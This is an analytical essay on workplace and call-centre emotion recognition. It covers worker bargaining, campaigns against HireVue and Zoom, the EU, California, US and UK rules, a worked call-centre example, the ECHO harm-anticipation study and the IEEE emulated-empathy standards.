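It is hard to predict whether the same holds for emotion recognition. People might value an appeal more because the judgement is about their feelings, or less because they can't prove what they felt. Repeating the experiment with "the system scores your facial expressions" as a seventh feature would help answer this.

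### Refusing alone and bargaining together

An agent who can't win disputes about her scores may prefer to refuse the scoring, but a legal right to request an alternative doesn't always guarantee one. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues note that the city's rules don't require employers to provide it. Refusing can be risky even when it is allowed. If 190 of 200 agents accept the software, a manager may suspect that the other ten are hiding something.

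People also go along with systems they think are wrong. In the experiment, 7.8 percent of participants doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply to employers that used it. An employer therefore can't treat a large number of applications as evidence that applicants consent to the system.

Collective bargaining reduces the risk to each person, because nobody has to refuse alone. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them within the company. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. An Austrian works council has a stronger right over monitoring that affects human dignity, because no board can consent in its place. Both arrangements come close to partnership on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

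These rights have limits, and many workplaces have no works council. In 2024 a Hamburg court refused to let a works council stop employees using ChatGPT at work through their private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. The right covers monitoring by the employer, not every use of AI at work. Callers have no seat on a call centre's works council, although the software may analyse their voices too.

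Unions can also bargain for limits where the law gives them no say over technology. In 2023 the Teamsters union and the US delivery company UPS agreed on a contract that ruled out driver-facing cameras in the company's vehicles. This removed a source of images that an emotion recognition system would need, although the contract wasn't about emotion recognition. It gave drivers an enforceable promise, but it doesn't show that UPS would otherwise have filmed their faces.

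British unions don't think employers usually give them this chance. The TUC's *Make Work Pay*, a submission from the UK's main federation of unions, cites a survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70 percent had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey is from 2020 and covers only one union's members, so it is weak evidence about British workers in general.

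### Two public campaigns

People who don't work for an operator, such as job applicants, can't bargain with it. They mostly depend on regulators, journalists and campaign groups.

HireVue used to analyse applicants' faces in recorded video interviews to help calculate an "employability score". In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company for unfair and deceptive practices. Three months later, MIT Technology Review's *Emotion AI researchers say overblown claims give their work a bad name* (2020) reported that there was no word on whether the commission would investigate. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces.

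Several things other than the complaint could explain HireVue's decision to stop analysing faces. An Illinois law on AI analysis of video interviews took effect in January 2020, and researchers and journalists criticised the product. HireVue said that its analysis of language had improved so much that faces now added little. Its chief executive also told Wired that the feature wasn't worth the concern it caused, so public criticism probably played some part. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that concern came from the complaint, and the commission had announced no action against HireVue by then.

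HireVue stopped using software to interpret applicants' faces, but it continued to score what they said. The challenge therefore removed one input and left automated assessment in place.

The campaign over Zoom achieved less. In April 2022 the news site Protocol reported that Zoom was looking into emotion recognition. The company had just launched a tool for sales teams that analysed meeting transcripts for signs of customers' sentiment and engagement. In May more than two dozen organisations, led by the campaign group Fight for the Future, asked Zoom to promise not to use emotion recognition at all. Zoom doesn't appear to have made that promise. It kept the sales tool and later renamed it Zoom Revenue Accelerator. The campaign drew attention to the plans and may have discouraged Zoom from analysing faces, but the lack of such a feature is weak evidence that the campaign was the reason.

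Other groups have challenged the technology itself. In December 2019 the research institute AI Now called for a ban on emotion recognition in important decisions about people's lives. Marda and Jakubowska, of the human rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, argued that the technology was at odds with human rights and that the EU was turning to it for easy answers to complex social problems. The EU later banned only some uses, and the timing doesn't show that these groups caused the ban.

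### What the law allows

According to Global Workplace Insider (2026), the EU's AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces since 2 February 2025. The ban also covers education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Business Reporter explains that the EU singled out work and education because employers and educators have much more power than employees and students, and because the science was in doubt.

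The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it wouldn't apply to an employer that analyses the mood of staff emails. Under the guidelines, the ban covers recruitment but not a call centre's analysis of its customers. The medical exception is narrow, and a general programme for monitoring stress or burnout wouldn't qualify.

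California took a different approach with AB 1883, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026, as the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) shows. Some pages written earlier that month still list the bill as awaiting his signature. The text sets no start date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed the previous year.

The law forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict their emotional state. The final text covers tools that collect employees' communications or behaviour as well as biometric data, so it should apply to software that infers emotions from messages. ABC News described it more narrowly, as a ban on using biometric data. The law defines an employee as a person employed by an employer, which seems to leave out job applicants. It also exempts some defence and aviation work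 where a federal rule or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

The safety clause may cause disputes. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version allowed surveillance tools for safety only if they did not use AI to infer emotions. The final version states only that the section doesn't prohibit using a tool "to ensure safety". An employer could argue that this permits emotion recognition whenever safety is the purpose, and a court may have to decide how much the clause allows.

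Employees also lost the right to sue that earlier versions of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would have given them. Amendments in a Senate committee removed it, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, which lists the association as part of a coalition against the bill. The final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, but it gives enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. An agent who suspects that her employer is breaking the law will mostly depend on one of them to act.

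The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but it is unclear from the text whether violations are counted per agent or per analysed call. A call centre with 200 agents would risk up to $100,000 if each agent counted as one violation. If each analysed call counted and each agent took 60 calls a day, it would risk up to $6 million a day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026), a bill introduced in June 2026, would restrict emotion prediction less than a general ban would. It would stop employers from using data to predict any emotion "that is unrelated to the work of the covered individual", and an operator would surely argue that an agent's irritation with callers is related to her work. Unlike California's law, the bill covers job applicants.

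The surveillance bill would also help people dispute results. Its definition of employee data includes information an employer has inferred and the outputs of automated systems, so it would cover emotion labels. The Office of Senator Edward Markey's *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (2026) states that workers could access and correct their data and review what an employer had used in decisions about them. The companion No Robot Bosses Act would let workers opt out of algorithmic management in favour of a human manager. Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *US HB9402* (2026) shows that the House version of the surveillance bill went to committee on 23 June. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

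Applied to a few typical cases, the differences look like this:

| Case | EU ban | California's AB 1883 | US federal bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring an agent's mood from her voice | Prohibited | Prohibited | Only if unrelated to her work |
| Scoring her mood from her emails | Outside the ban, on the Commission's reading | Prohibited | Only if unrelated to her work |
| Scoring an applicant's mood from his face | Prohibited | Probably not covered | Only if unrelated to the work |
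| Scoring a caller's mood from his voice | Not prohibited | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| An alarm for a drowsy lorry driver | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

### The British proposal to consult workers

The UK is considering how employers should introduce monitoring technology, and according to Global Workplace Insider it doesn't appear to be planning a ban like the EU's. The government's consultation ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026 and covered practices ranging from location tracking to automated performance scores. Its checklist of workplace monitoring included heart rate and signs of fatigue but didn't mention emotions.

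The government set out three options. The first was a statutory code of practice, which would describe good conduct without creating a duty to consult. A tribunal could adjust compensation by up to 25 percent if a worker won an existing type of claim, such as unfair dismissal, and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code. The second option was a legal duty to consult and negotiate with a union or elected representatives. The third was guidance with no legal force. The government stated no settled preference and left open the possibility of doing nothing.

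Even the duty to negotiate would not give workers a veto. Employers would have to start in good time and try to reach agreement, but they could go ahead without one. If an employer skipped the process, a tribunal could award compensation, but the software could stay in place. This falls somewhere between consultation and partnership on Arnstein's ladder.

The TUC welcomed the consultation and reminded the Labour government of its party's promise that, "at a minimum", proposals to introduce surveillance technology would be subject to consultation and negotiation with a view to agreement. Neither a code nor guidance would fulfil this promise. The TUC argues that employers who leave workers out also lose their expertise and trust, which makes the technology less effective.

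Employers' concerns are mostly practical. The government acknowledges that mandatory negotiation would take up their time and possibly involve legal fees, particularly in smaller firms. It also points out that monitoring is often introduced in stages, through pilots and updates, so it may be unclear when the duty to negotiate begins. This is a problem for emotion recognition because an employer may acquire it without proposing it, for example if a meeting platform adds a mood score in an update. A law could address this by requiring consultation before anyone switches the feature on.

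### Bans or consultation

A ban protects people who can't safely refuse, even in workplaces without a union. Under a ban, an agent with depression doesn't have to explain why she dislikes the software, find colleagues who agree with her or risk annoying her manager. Consultation depends on somebody speaking up, which may achieve nothing if the employer can go ahead anyway.

But bans also prevent uses that some people want. In the survey of American workers by Corvite and colleagues, one man wanted software to alert his employers when he was burnt out. The EU's ban would probably prevent this if the software read his face or voice, even if he consented. The respondent who hoped for early warning of a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder would lose less, because an app that she chose herself and kept from her employer could provide it and is unlikely to fall under the EU's or California's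 ban.

In 2020, MIT Technology Review reported that many researchers in the field wanted regulation but thought a ban would be too broad. The data scientist Nuria Oliver suggested that companies should have to prove that their products meet a safety standard, as makers of food and medicines do. Rosalind Picard wanted all use to be opt-in. Meredith Whittaker, then co-director of AI Now, proposed first stopping deployment in areas such as job screening, then paying for research, and loosening the ban if the products turned out to work. Stopping deployment first puts the burden of uncertainty on vendors, which seems right when the alternative is to put it on applicants. She added that people should still be able to contest the systems after the ban was loosened.

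The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes such restrictions, thinks critics contradict themselves when they complain that the technology reads people's private feelings and also that it doesn't work. It argues that ineffective software can't violate anyone's privacy. This would be a good objection if software were always right or always wrong, but software that is right 60 percent of the time exposes some people's feelings and misdescribes others', and the people being measured don't know which will happen to them. A camera pointed at someone's face all day is also intrusive, even if the analysis is worthless.

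Lawmakers have restricted a doubtful and intrusive technology before. Picard gave the example of the US Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stops most private employers from using lie detectors. She regards lie detectors as essentially an affective computing technology. Few people would think it enough for an employer to consult staff before giving them lie detector tests.

Consultation can cover uses of emotion recognition that a ban does not. A German works council can negotiate over the analysis of staff emails, which the EU's ban doesn't cover. It can also ask who sees a safety alarm and how long the employer keeps the record, details that no legislature could settle for every workplace. Consultation mainly helps employees who have representatives. Neither the EU's workplace ban nor a works council protects callers and patients.

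Affected people can also use their collective voice to get a ban, which makes the choice less stark. The California Labor Federation, which represents unions, sponsored AB 1883. Its members obtained a rule that also protects employees without a union, but not the right to enforce it themselves.

The best rule for workplaces would probably be to ban employers from inferring individuals' emotions unless there is good evidence of a medical or safety benefit and the employees' elected representatives also agree. Where employees have no elected representatives, the ban would stand. This would delay some useful safety tools, so a regulator might need the power to approve an urgent one temporarily.

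Representatives could still agree to something that harms a minority of the people they represent. In return for higher pay, a union might accept a fatigue detector that misreads the few drivers with drooping eyelids. German law limits such bargains. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a conciliation board's ruling that had allowed an insurer to track its claims handlers' work continuously and in detail, because the tracking violated their personal rights. A driver whom the detector misreads should likewise keep the right to ask for a different safety check, even if the union has accepted the detector.

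## Turning objections into measures against harm

An objection prevents harm only if somebody with power over the system, usually the operator or the developer, acts on it. Objections such as "it thinks I'm angry" or "this thing is creepy" can be hard to act on. Mohammad advises developers to give users a way to report problems, to set aside resources for unexpected harms, and to document a system's effects on society. An operator also needs a routine for deciding what to do about each report.

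### From an objection to a decision

The routine can have seven steps:

1. Record the objection in the person's own words. A form that offers only "inaccurate result" as a category will turn "stop listening to me" into a complaint about accuracy.
2. Identify the assumption that the objection disputes. It helps to ask whether the person would still object if the result were always right, and if nobody else could see it.
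3. Describe the harm and who bears it. The people worst affected may not be the ones who complain, and some may not know that the system exists.
4. Choose a response. Start with the strongest one, and move to a weaker one only for a reason that the person who objected could check.
5. Name one person who is responsible for carrying out the response, with a deadline and a budget.
6. Tell the person who objected what will happen and why, even if the answer is no.
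7. Check later whether the harm fell, using a measure chosen before the change.

The answers to the two questions in step 2 largely show what a person objects to. Suppose an agent complains that the software labeled her irritable. If a correct result would satisfy her, she objects to how accurately the software interprets voices. If she would accept correct results that only she could see, she objects to her employer's access. If she would still object, she doesn't want to be measured at all.

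The loose terminology that Greene described can make an objection seem broader than it is. An agent who says she hates "the emotion AI" may mean only the icon that appears when she sounds tired. The opposite mistake is more convenient for an operator. When an agent objects to the whole system, the operator can remove the icon and treat her objection as settled.

### Seven responses, from strongest to weakest

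| Response | Example | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build or buy the system | A hospital hires a psychologist instead of commissioning a mood app | The problem that the system was meant to solve |
| Change the task | Software counts repeat calls about the same bill instead of inferring anger | Any monitoring that the new task needs |
| Restrict the use | A fatigue alarm sounds in the lorry's cab and sends nothing to the employer | The measurement of everyone still covered |
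| Change the data or categories | A developer adds recordings of slurred speech and removes the label "hostile" | The measurement, and decisions based on it |
| Show uncertainty | The screen shows "unclear" when the model has low confidence | The same, if supervisors ignore the warning |
| Provide redress | A manager deletes a wrong score and repays a lost bonus | Harm to people who never complain, and to others until they win |
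| Give notice | A recorded message tells callers that software will analyse their voices | Everything except the surprise |

The responses near the top remove a cause of harm, while those near the bottom leave the system running and depend on someone to heed a warning, file an appeal or hang up. Safety engineers rank precautions in much the same way, and prefer removing a dangerous machine to giving workers protective gloves.

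A strong response to an objection isn't always the best one. Refusing to build a fatigue alarm, for example, could lead to deaths. Telling people that a system is in use is a weak measure on its own, but they need to be told whatever else the operator does, because they can't object to a system they don't know about.

*Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023), a review of 43 articles, cites arguments that AI developers often prioritise problems such as unrepresentative data because those have technical fixes. It also cites a warning about the "fallacy of the broken part", in which repairing one component distracts people from what is wrong with the organisation around it. For example, a call centre might retrain its model every quarter without ever asking why it scores its staff.

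### When the system works as designed

Mohammad tells developers to expect harm even when a system works "correctly". Software that makes no mistakes can still cause a loss of privacy and extra emotional labour. It may also harden stereotypes about emotions and alienate people from their own emotions, two possible effects that Katirai reports from Steinert and Friedrich.

This is why the weaker responses can't satisfy someone who objects to being measured at all. Changing the data or the categories gives her a different result. An uncertainty display gives her supervisor a reason to trust the result less, redress lets her dispute it, and notice lets her know it exists. In every case the software has already analysed her voice. Some responses may make things worse for her, because retraining can require more recordings of people like her, and an appeal can require her to tell a manager what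 she was feeling.

If a person objects to having her emotions analyzed, developers can meet her objection by not building the system or by changing its task to one that doesn't involve her emotions. Restricting the system's use meets her objection only if the restriction stops the analysis. A rule about who may see the results isn't enough, because the system would still analyze her emotions.

Operators often offer group averages as a compromise, and in the survey by Roemmich and Andalibi people were more positive about some group-level purposes. But averages can still be used against a group. Mohammad quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who compares most of us to sardines in a net meant to catch the shoal rather than any particular fish. If a manager learns that the night shift is resentful and breaks it up, the agents are harmed even though the report named none of them.

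An operator can sometimes justify overruling an objection to measurement, such as when a driver is falling asleep. It should then record that it overruled the objection and why. Writing "model retrained" in the response column would wrongly suggest that the operator had done something the driver asked for.

### A tool that scores angry callers

Imagine an energy supplier whose call centre has 200 agents. It buys a tool that rates each caller's anger from 0 to 100 every few seconds. When the rating goes above 70, the tool alerts a supervisor and marks the caller's account. The next time marked callers ring, they have to wait for a senior agent, which adds about nine minutes. The phone system records both voices on one track, so the tool analyses the agents as well. Supervisors also receive each agent's average score.

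Martin, a caller who is hard of hearing, complains, "I talk loudly because I can't hear myself. Now I always end up in the slow queue." Leila, an agent, says, "You told us it was for the customers, but it listens to me eight hours a day. I don't care if it's right." When asked the questions in step 2, Martin says he wouldn't mind an accurate tool, but Leila would.

| Step | Martin's objection | Leila's objection |
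|---|---|---|
| Assumption disputed | A loud voice shows anger | Accurate measurement does her no harm |
| Harm, and who bears it | Longer waits, for callers who are hard of hearing | Constant monitoring, for all 200 agents |
| Response | Change the data: retrain the model with calm calls from hard-of-hearing people, and delete wrong marks | Restrict the use: send only the caller's voice to the tool, and stop reporting averages for each agent |
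| Person responsible | The customer service manager, who can withhold payment from the vendor | The head of telephony |
| Report back | A letter to Martin, and a notice through a hard-of-hearing people's organisation | A briefing on every shift, with the new settings in writing |
| Later check | Test calls before and after retraining | An engineer chosen by the agents inspects what the tool receives |

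To meet Leila's objection, the company has to record her voice and the caller's on separate tracks and keep hers away from the tool. Retraining can't meet it, however good the model becomes. The engineer needs to test that the tracks stay separate, because an agent's voice can leak onto the caller's track through a speakerphone. The company also has to remove the averages. They were meant to describe callers, but supervisors would use them to judge agents, and an agent who handles disconnections will have angrier callers than one who handles house moves. In the EU, analysing the agents' voices for emotion would also be illegal.

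To check on Martin's problem, 20 hard-of-hearing volunteers each make five calm calls before the retraining and five after. The tool wrongly flags 30 of the first 100 calls and 12 of the second 100. But the vendor also made the tool less sensitive for everyone between the two rounds, and wrong flags on calm calls from 20 other volunteers fell from 8 to 5 in 100. If the new setting lowered both groups' rates by the same number of percentage points, it explains three points of the 18-point fall, which leaves 15 for the retraining. The company still has work to do, because hard-of-hearing callers remain more than twice as likely as the others to get a wrong flag.

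Complaints would have been a poor measure. They may fall because people have given up, or rise because Martin's letter showed that complaining works.

Then another caller, Joan, writes: "Of course I was angry. You cut off my heating by mistake. Why is that on my file?" The tool was right that Joan was angry, and a more accurate model would put more people like her on file. But several agents want to keep the alerts, because a supervisor can take over when callers threaten them. Leila's remedy of removing the agent's voice has also made things worse for callers, because one who lost his temper with a rude agent now looks as if he lost it for no reason.

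A vote wouldn't settle this fairly, because callers far outnumber agents but agents encounter the tool much more often. It is more useful to ask what each side needs. Agents need help during an abusive call, and a button that summons a supervisor would provide it without inferring anyone's emotions. They can hear a caller shouting without software, and they don't need a lasting record of who was angry.

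An agent might press the button too readily for callers whose accents she dislikes, or avoid it because asking for help looks like failure. Supervisors would need to review a sample of the calls and keep the number of presses out of performance reviews.

Suppose the company deletes all the marks on accounts, introduces the button, and keeps the alerts for a three-month trial on calls where the caller hasn't declined analysis. On those calls, agents report 200 cases of abuse. They pressed the button in 188. The tool alerted a supervisor in nine of the other 12, but it also raised 1,500 alerts on calls without any abuse. The company should probably switch the tool off and find out why agents didn't press the button in those 12 calls. The nine calls matter, but the company may be able to help those agents without scoring every caller who hasn't declined.

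In that case, the company has wasted its money on retraining the model. It dealt with Martin's objection first because everyone could agree on it. If it had first asked callers and agents whether they wanted the tool at all, it could have deleted Martin's mark without retraining the model.

### Anticipating harms before anyone complains

The company heard from Martin only after somebody had spent time in the slow queue. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) try to find harms earlier by asking people to imagine how a flawed system would harm someone. They applied their method to software for diagnosing disease and for hiring, not to emotion recognition.

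The researchers first had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, propose people and organisations with a stake in each system, then cut each list to four. For diagnosis, these were a patient, marginalised groups of patients, the developer and the healthcare institution. The researchers then used GPT-4 to write short scenarios in which one of the four encounters a system with one of five kinds of bias. After reading a scenario, participants chose up to two harms from a list that included lost opportunities, extra work, loss of control and violations of privacy. A separate list covered harms to groups, such as stereotyping.

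The participants were 251 students from two European universities, mostly aged 18 to 25 and mostly studying technical subjects. Each attended a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm and then judged two scenarios. GPT-4 also judged every scenario, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

The result is a matrix with a row for each stakeholder, a column for each kind of bias, and the most commonly chosen harms in each cell. Here is part of the one for diagnosis, turned on its side:

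| Kind of bias | What goes wrong | Top choice for a patient | Top choice for marginalised patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The training data leave out some kinds of people | Worse health and well-being (60%) | Stereotyping (67%) |
| Measurement | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for what matters | Worse health and well-being (63%) | Stereotyping (79%) |
| Algorithmic | Design choices cause more errors for some groups | Worse health and well-being (80%) | Stereotyping (67%) |
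| Evaluation | The test data or scores don't suit the intended users | Worse health and well-being, and lost opportunities (both 56%) | Alienation (44%) |
| Deployment | People use the system in a way it wasn't designed for | Worse health and well-being (47%) | Stereotyping (42%) |

A matrix like this could help a developer notice who might be harmed by a decision about data before the decision is final. Tantalaki and colleagues suggest responding by correcting the source of the bias, adding safeguards, documenting and monitoring the expected harm, or restricting development or deployment when a severe harm can't be reduced enough.

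The links between particular biases and particular harms are less certain. The researchers tested whether the mix of harms changed with the kind of bias for each of the eight combinations of system and stakeholder. The change was statistically significant by the usual standard for only one combination, the marginalised patients. Four more met a looser standard that the researchers adopted because the study was exploratory. Within those five, they found 23 pairings of a bias with a harm that people chose more often than expected. But there were 205 possible pairings, and about 5 percent of them, or roughly ten, would meet the researchers' cut-off by chance alone.

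One of the 23 connects unrepresentative data in a hiring system to "technology-facilitated violence" against its developer. Each scenario received about 16 responses, so the 12 percent who chose this harm were about two people. The researchers acknowledge that some participants chose it for scenarios that involved no violence.

They also acknowledge that students are not the people in the scenarios, though many will have been patients or job applicants. They note too that the matrix records which harms people find plausible, not which ones occur. They left out harms to society because these are hard to trace to a particular design decision.

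The matrix's biggest limitation for emotion recognition is that every column describes a flaw. Martin's objection would fit under representation or measurement. Leila's and Joan's objections don't fit any column, because the tool could harm them even if it had none of the five biases. A call centre that wanted to use the method should add a column headed "works as intended" and ask agents and callers, rather than students, to fill in the matrix.

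### What the guidance recommends

Mohammad first recommends that developers centre people, especially those from marginalised communities, so that they have "the agency to shape the design process". He also recommends keeping part of a project's funding for work with marginalised communities, and considering that people may not want their emotions inferred at all. He quotes the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian, who says that privacy means "You have to be the one to make the decision."

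He wants people to be able to contest results in ways that also teach them how a system works. For example, an agent could say the same sentence quietly and then loudly, and watch the anger score change. But he doesn't specify how much agency people should have or who decides when they and the developer disagree. He also warns that following the list doesn't guarantee ethical conduct.

Other guidelines cover participation less. Katirai found five sets of guidelines in the articles she reviewed, including Ong's, and sorted their 57 items into 13 themes. The most common was a defined scope for the technology's use, with seven items, followed by ethical decision-making, fairness and privacy, with six each. None of the themes is participation. The closest are respect for users, oversight, and user control, which covers customising a system, giving feedback and deleting one's data. Users can do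 these things only after somebody else has designed the system. Because one researcher sorted the items, a recommendation to involve people could have been placed under another theme, but it evidently wasn't common enough to get its own.

One guideline in her review is that developers should build nothing they wouldn't want used on themselves. This is a decent test of conscience, but it doesn't replace asking the people affected, because a developer who has never been timed at work may sincerely not mind the idea of having his voice scored all day.

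The engineers' association IEEE has published a standard for this kind of technology, the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy* (IEEE 7014, 2024). It covers developing, deploying and decommissioning systems that imitate aspects of human empathy. IEEE says the standard is meant to give practical guidance that promotes human flourishing and protects users from bias, abuse or exploitation. In a call centre, that protection would have to cover agents and callers as well as the supervisors who use the tool.

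The working group that drafted it wanted to protect all stakeholders, including those who usually have no voice in how technologies are built, according to Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021). The group didn't want to prescribe a single correct ethics, but it feared that vague guidance would enable "ethical whitewashing", so it combined requirements with tools that let developers assess their own products. It called its own efforts to include a diverse range of people "a work in progress". When it proposed testing the draft on particular groups of users, its examples were skilled AI developers and data scientists.

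IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* holds makers responsible for explaining to anyone potentially affected how a system selects emotional data, models people's states and acts on the results. Even this demanding form of notice still counts as informing on Arnstein's ladder, because Leila could understand the explanation perfectly and have no way to change the system.

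In February 2026, IEEE approved an extension, IEEE 7014.1, for general-purpose AI sold as a companion, assistant or other partner. The Emotional AI Lab, whose head chaired the working group, summarises it in six points, which include disclosing that the AI is a machine, not exploiting emotion, and protecting children and vulnerable users. Involving affected people isn't one of the six, though the full standard may cover it.

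All of this guidance is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) argues that such standards can still complement legislation, especially where developers need detailed recommendations. Operators can also write a standard into a purchase contract. The energy supplier, for example, could have required the vendor to follow IEEE 7014 and, separately, to show which agents and callers had taken part in the design and what they had changed.

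### Whether engagement reduces harm

Good recommendations don't necessarily reduce harm. ECHO, the MorphCast study by Howell and colleagues, and ECNL's pilot with Discord all produced findings or advice. Amsterdam went further and made changes, including to how long the city kept data. None of the four projects compared harm before and after people took part.

Amsterdam's changes are still some evidence. Keeping data for less time should reduce the risk to people in the street, because deleted data can't leak. But this is an inference, and nobody measured the difference.

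Even a good before-and-after comparison might not show that participation caused the improvement. In the invented example, the test calls show that retraining reduced wrong flags, but a careful vendor might have thought of testing the tool on hard-of-hearing callers without Martin. To isolate the effect of participation, an operator with 20 call centres could randomly pick ten where agents and callers help choose the safeguards, and let the vendor choose them in the other ten. After a year, it could compare the two groups on wrongly flagged callers, waiting times, sick leave and resignations.

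With only 20 centres, such a trial would detect only large effects. Agents who move between centres or talk to each other would make the comparison less reliable. Morale might also improve simply because someone asked agents their opinion, which would be a benefit but wouldn't show that the safeguards were better.

The trial would also have to account for participants who reject the tool. If agents in four of the centres decide against it, those centres will have no flags to count, and an analyst who drops them for lack of data will exclude the cases where participation changed the most. The operator therefore needs some measures it can collect with or without the tool, such as waiting times and reports of abuse. It should let agents and callers help choose them, because on its own it might count only the harms that cost it money.

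Few operators will run a trial like this, but most could check what happened after a change. Guidelines seldom stress even these checks. Oversight, which includes monitoring a system's "actual outcomes" rather than its "intended effects", was the smallest theme in Katirai's review, with two of the 57 items.
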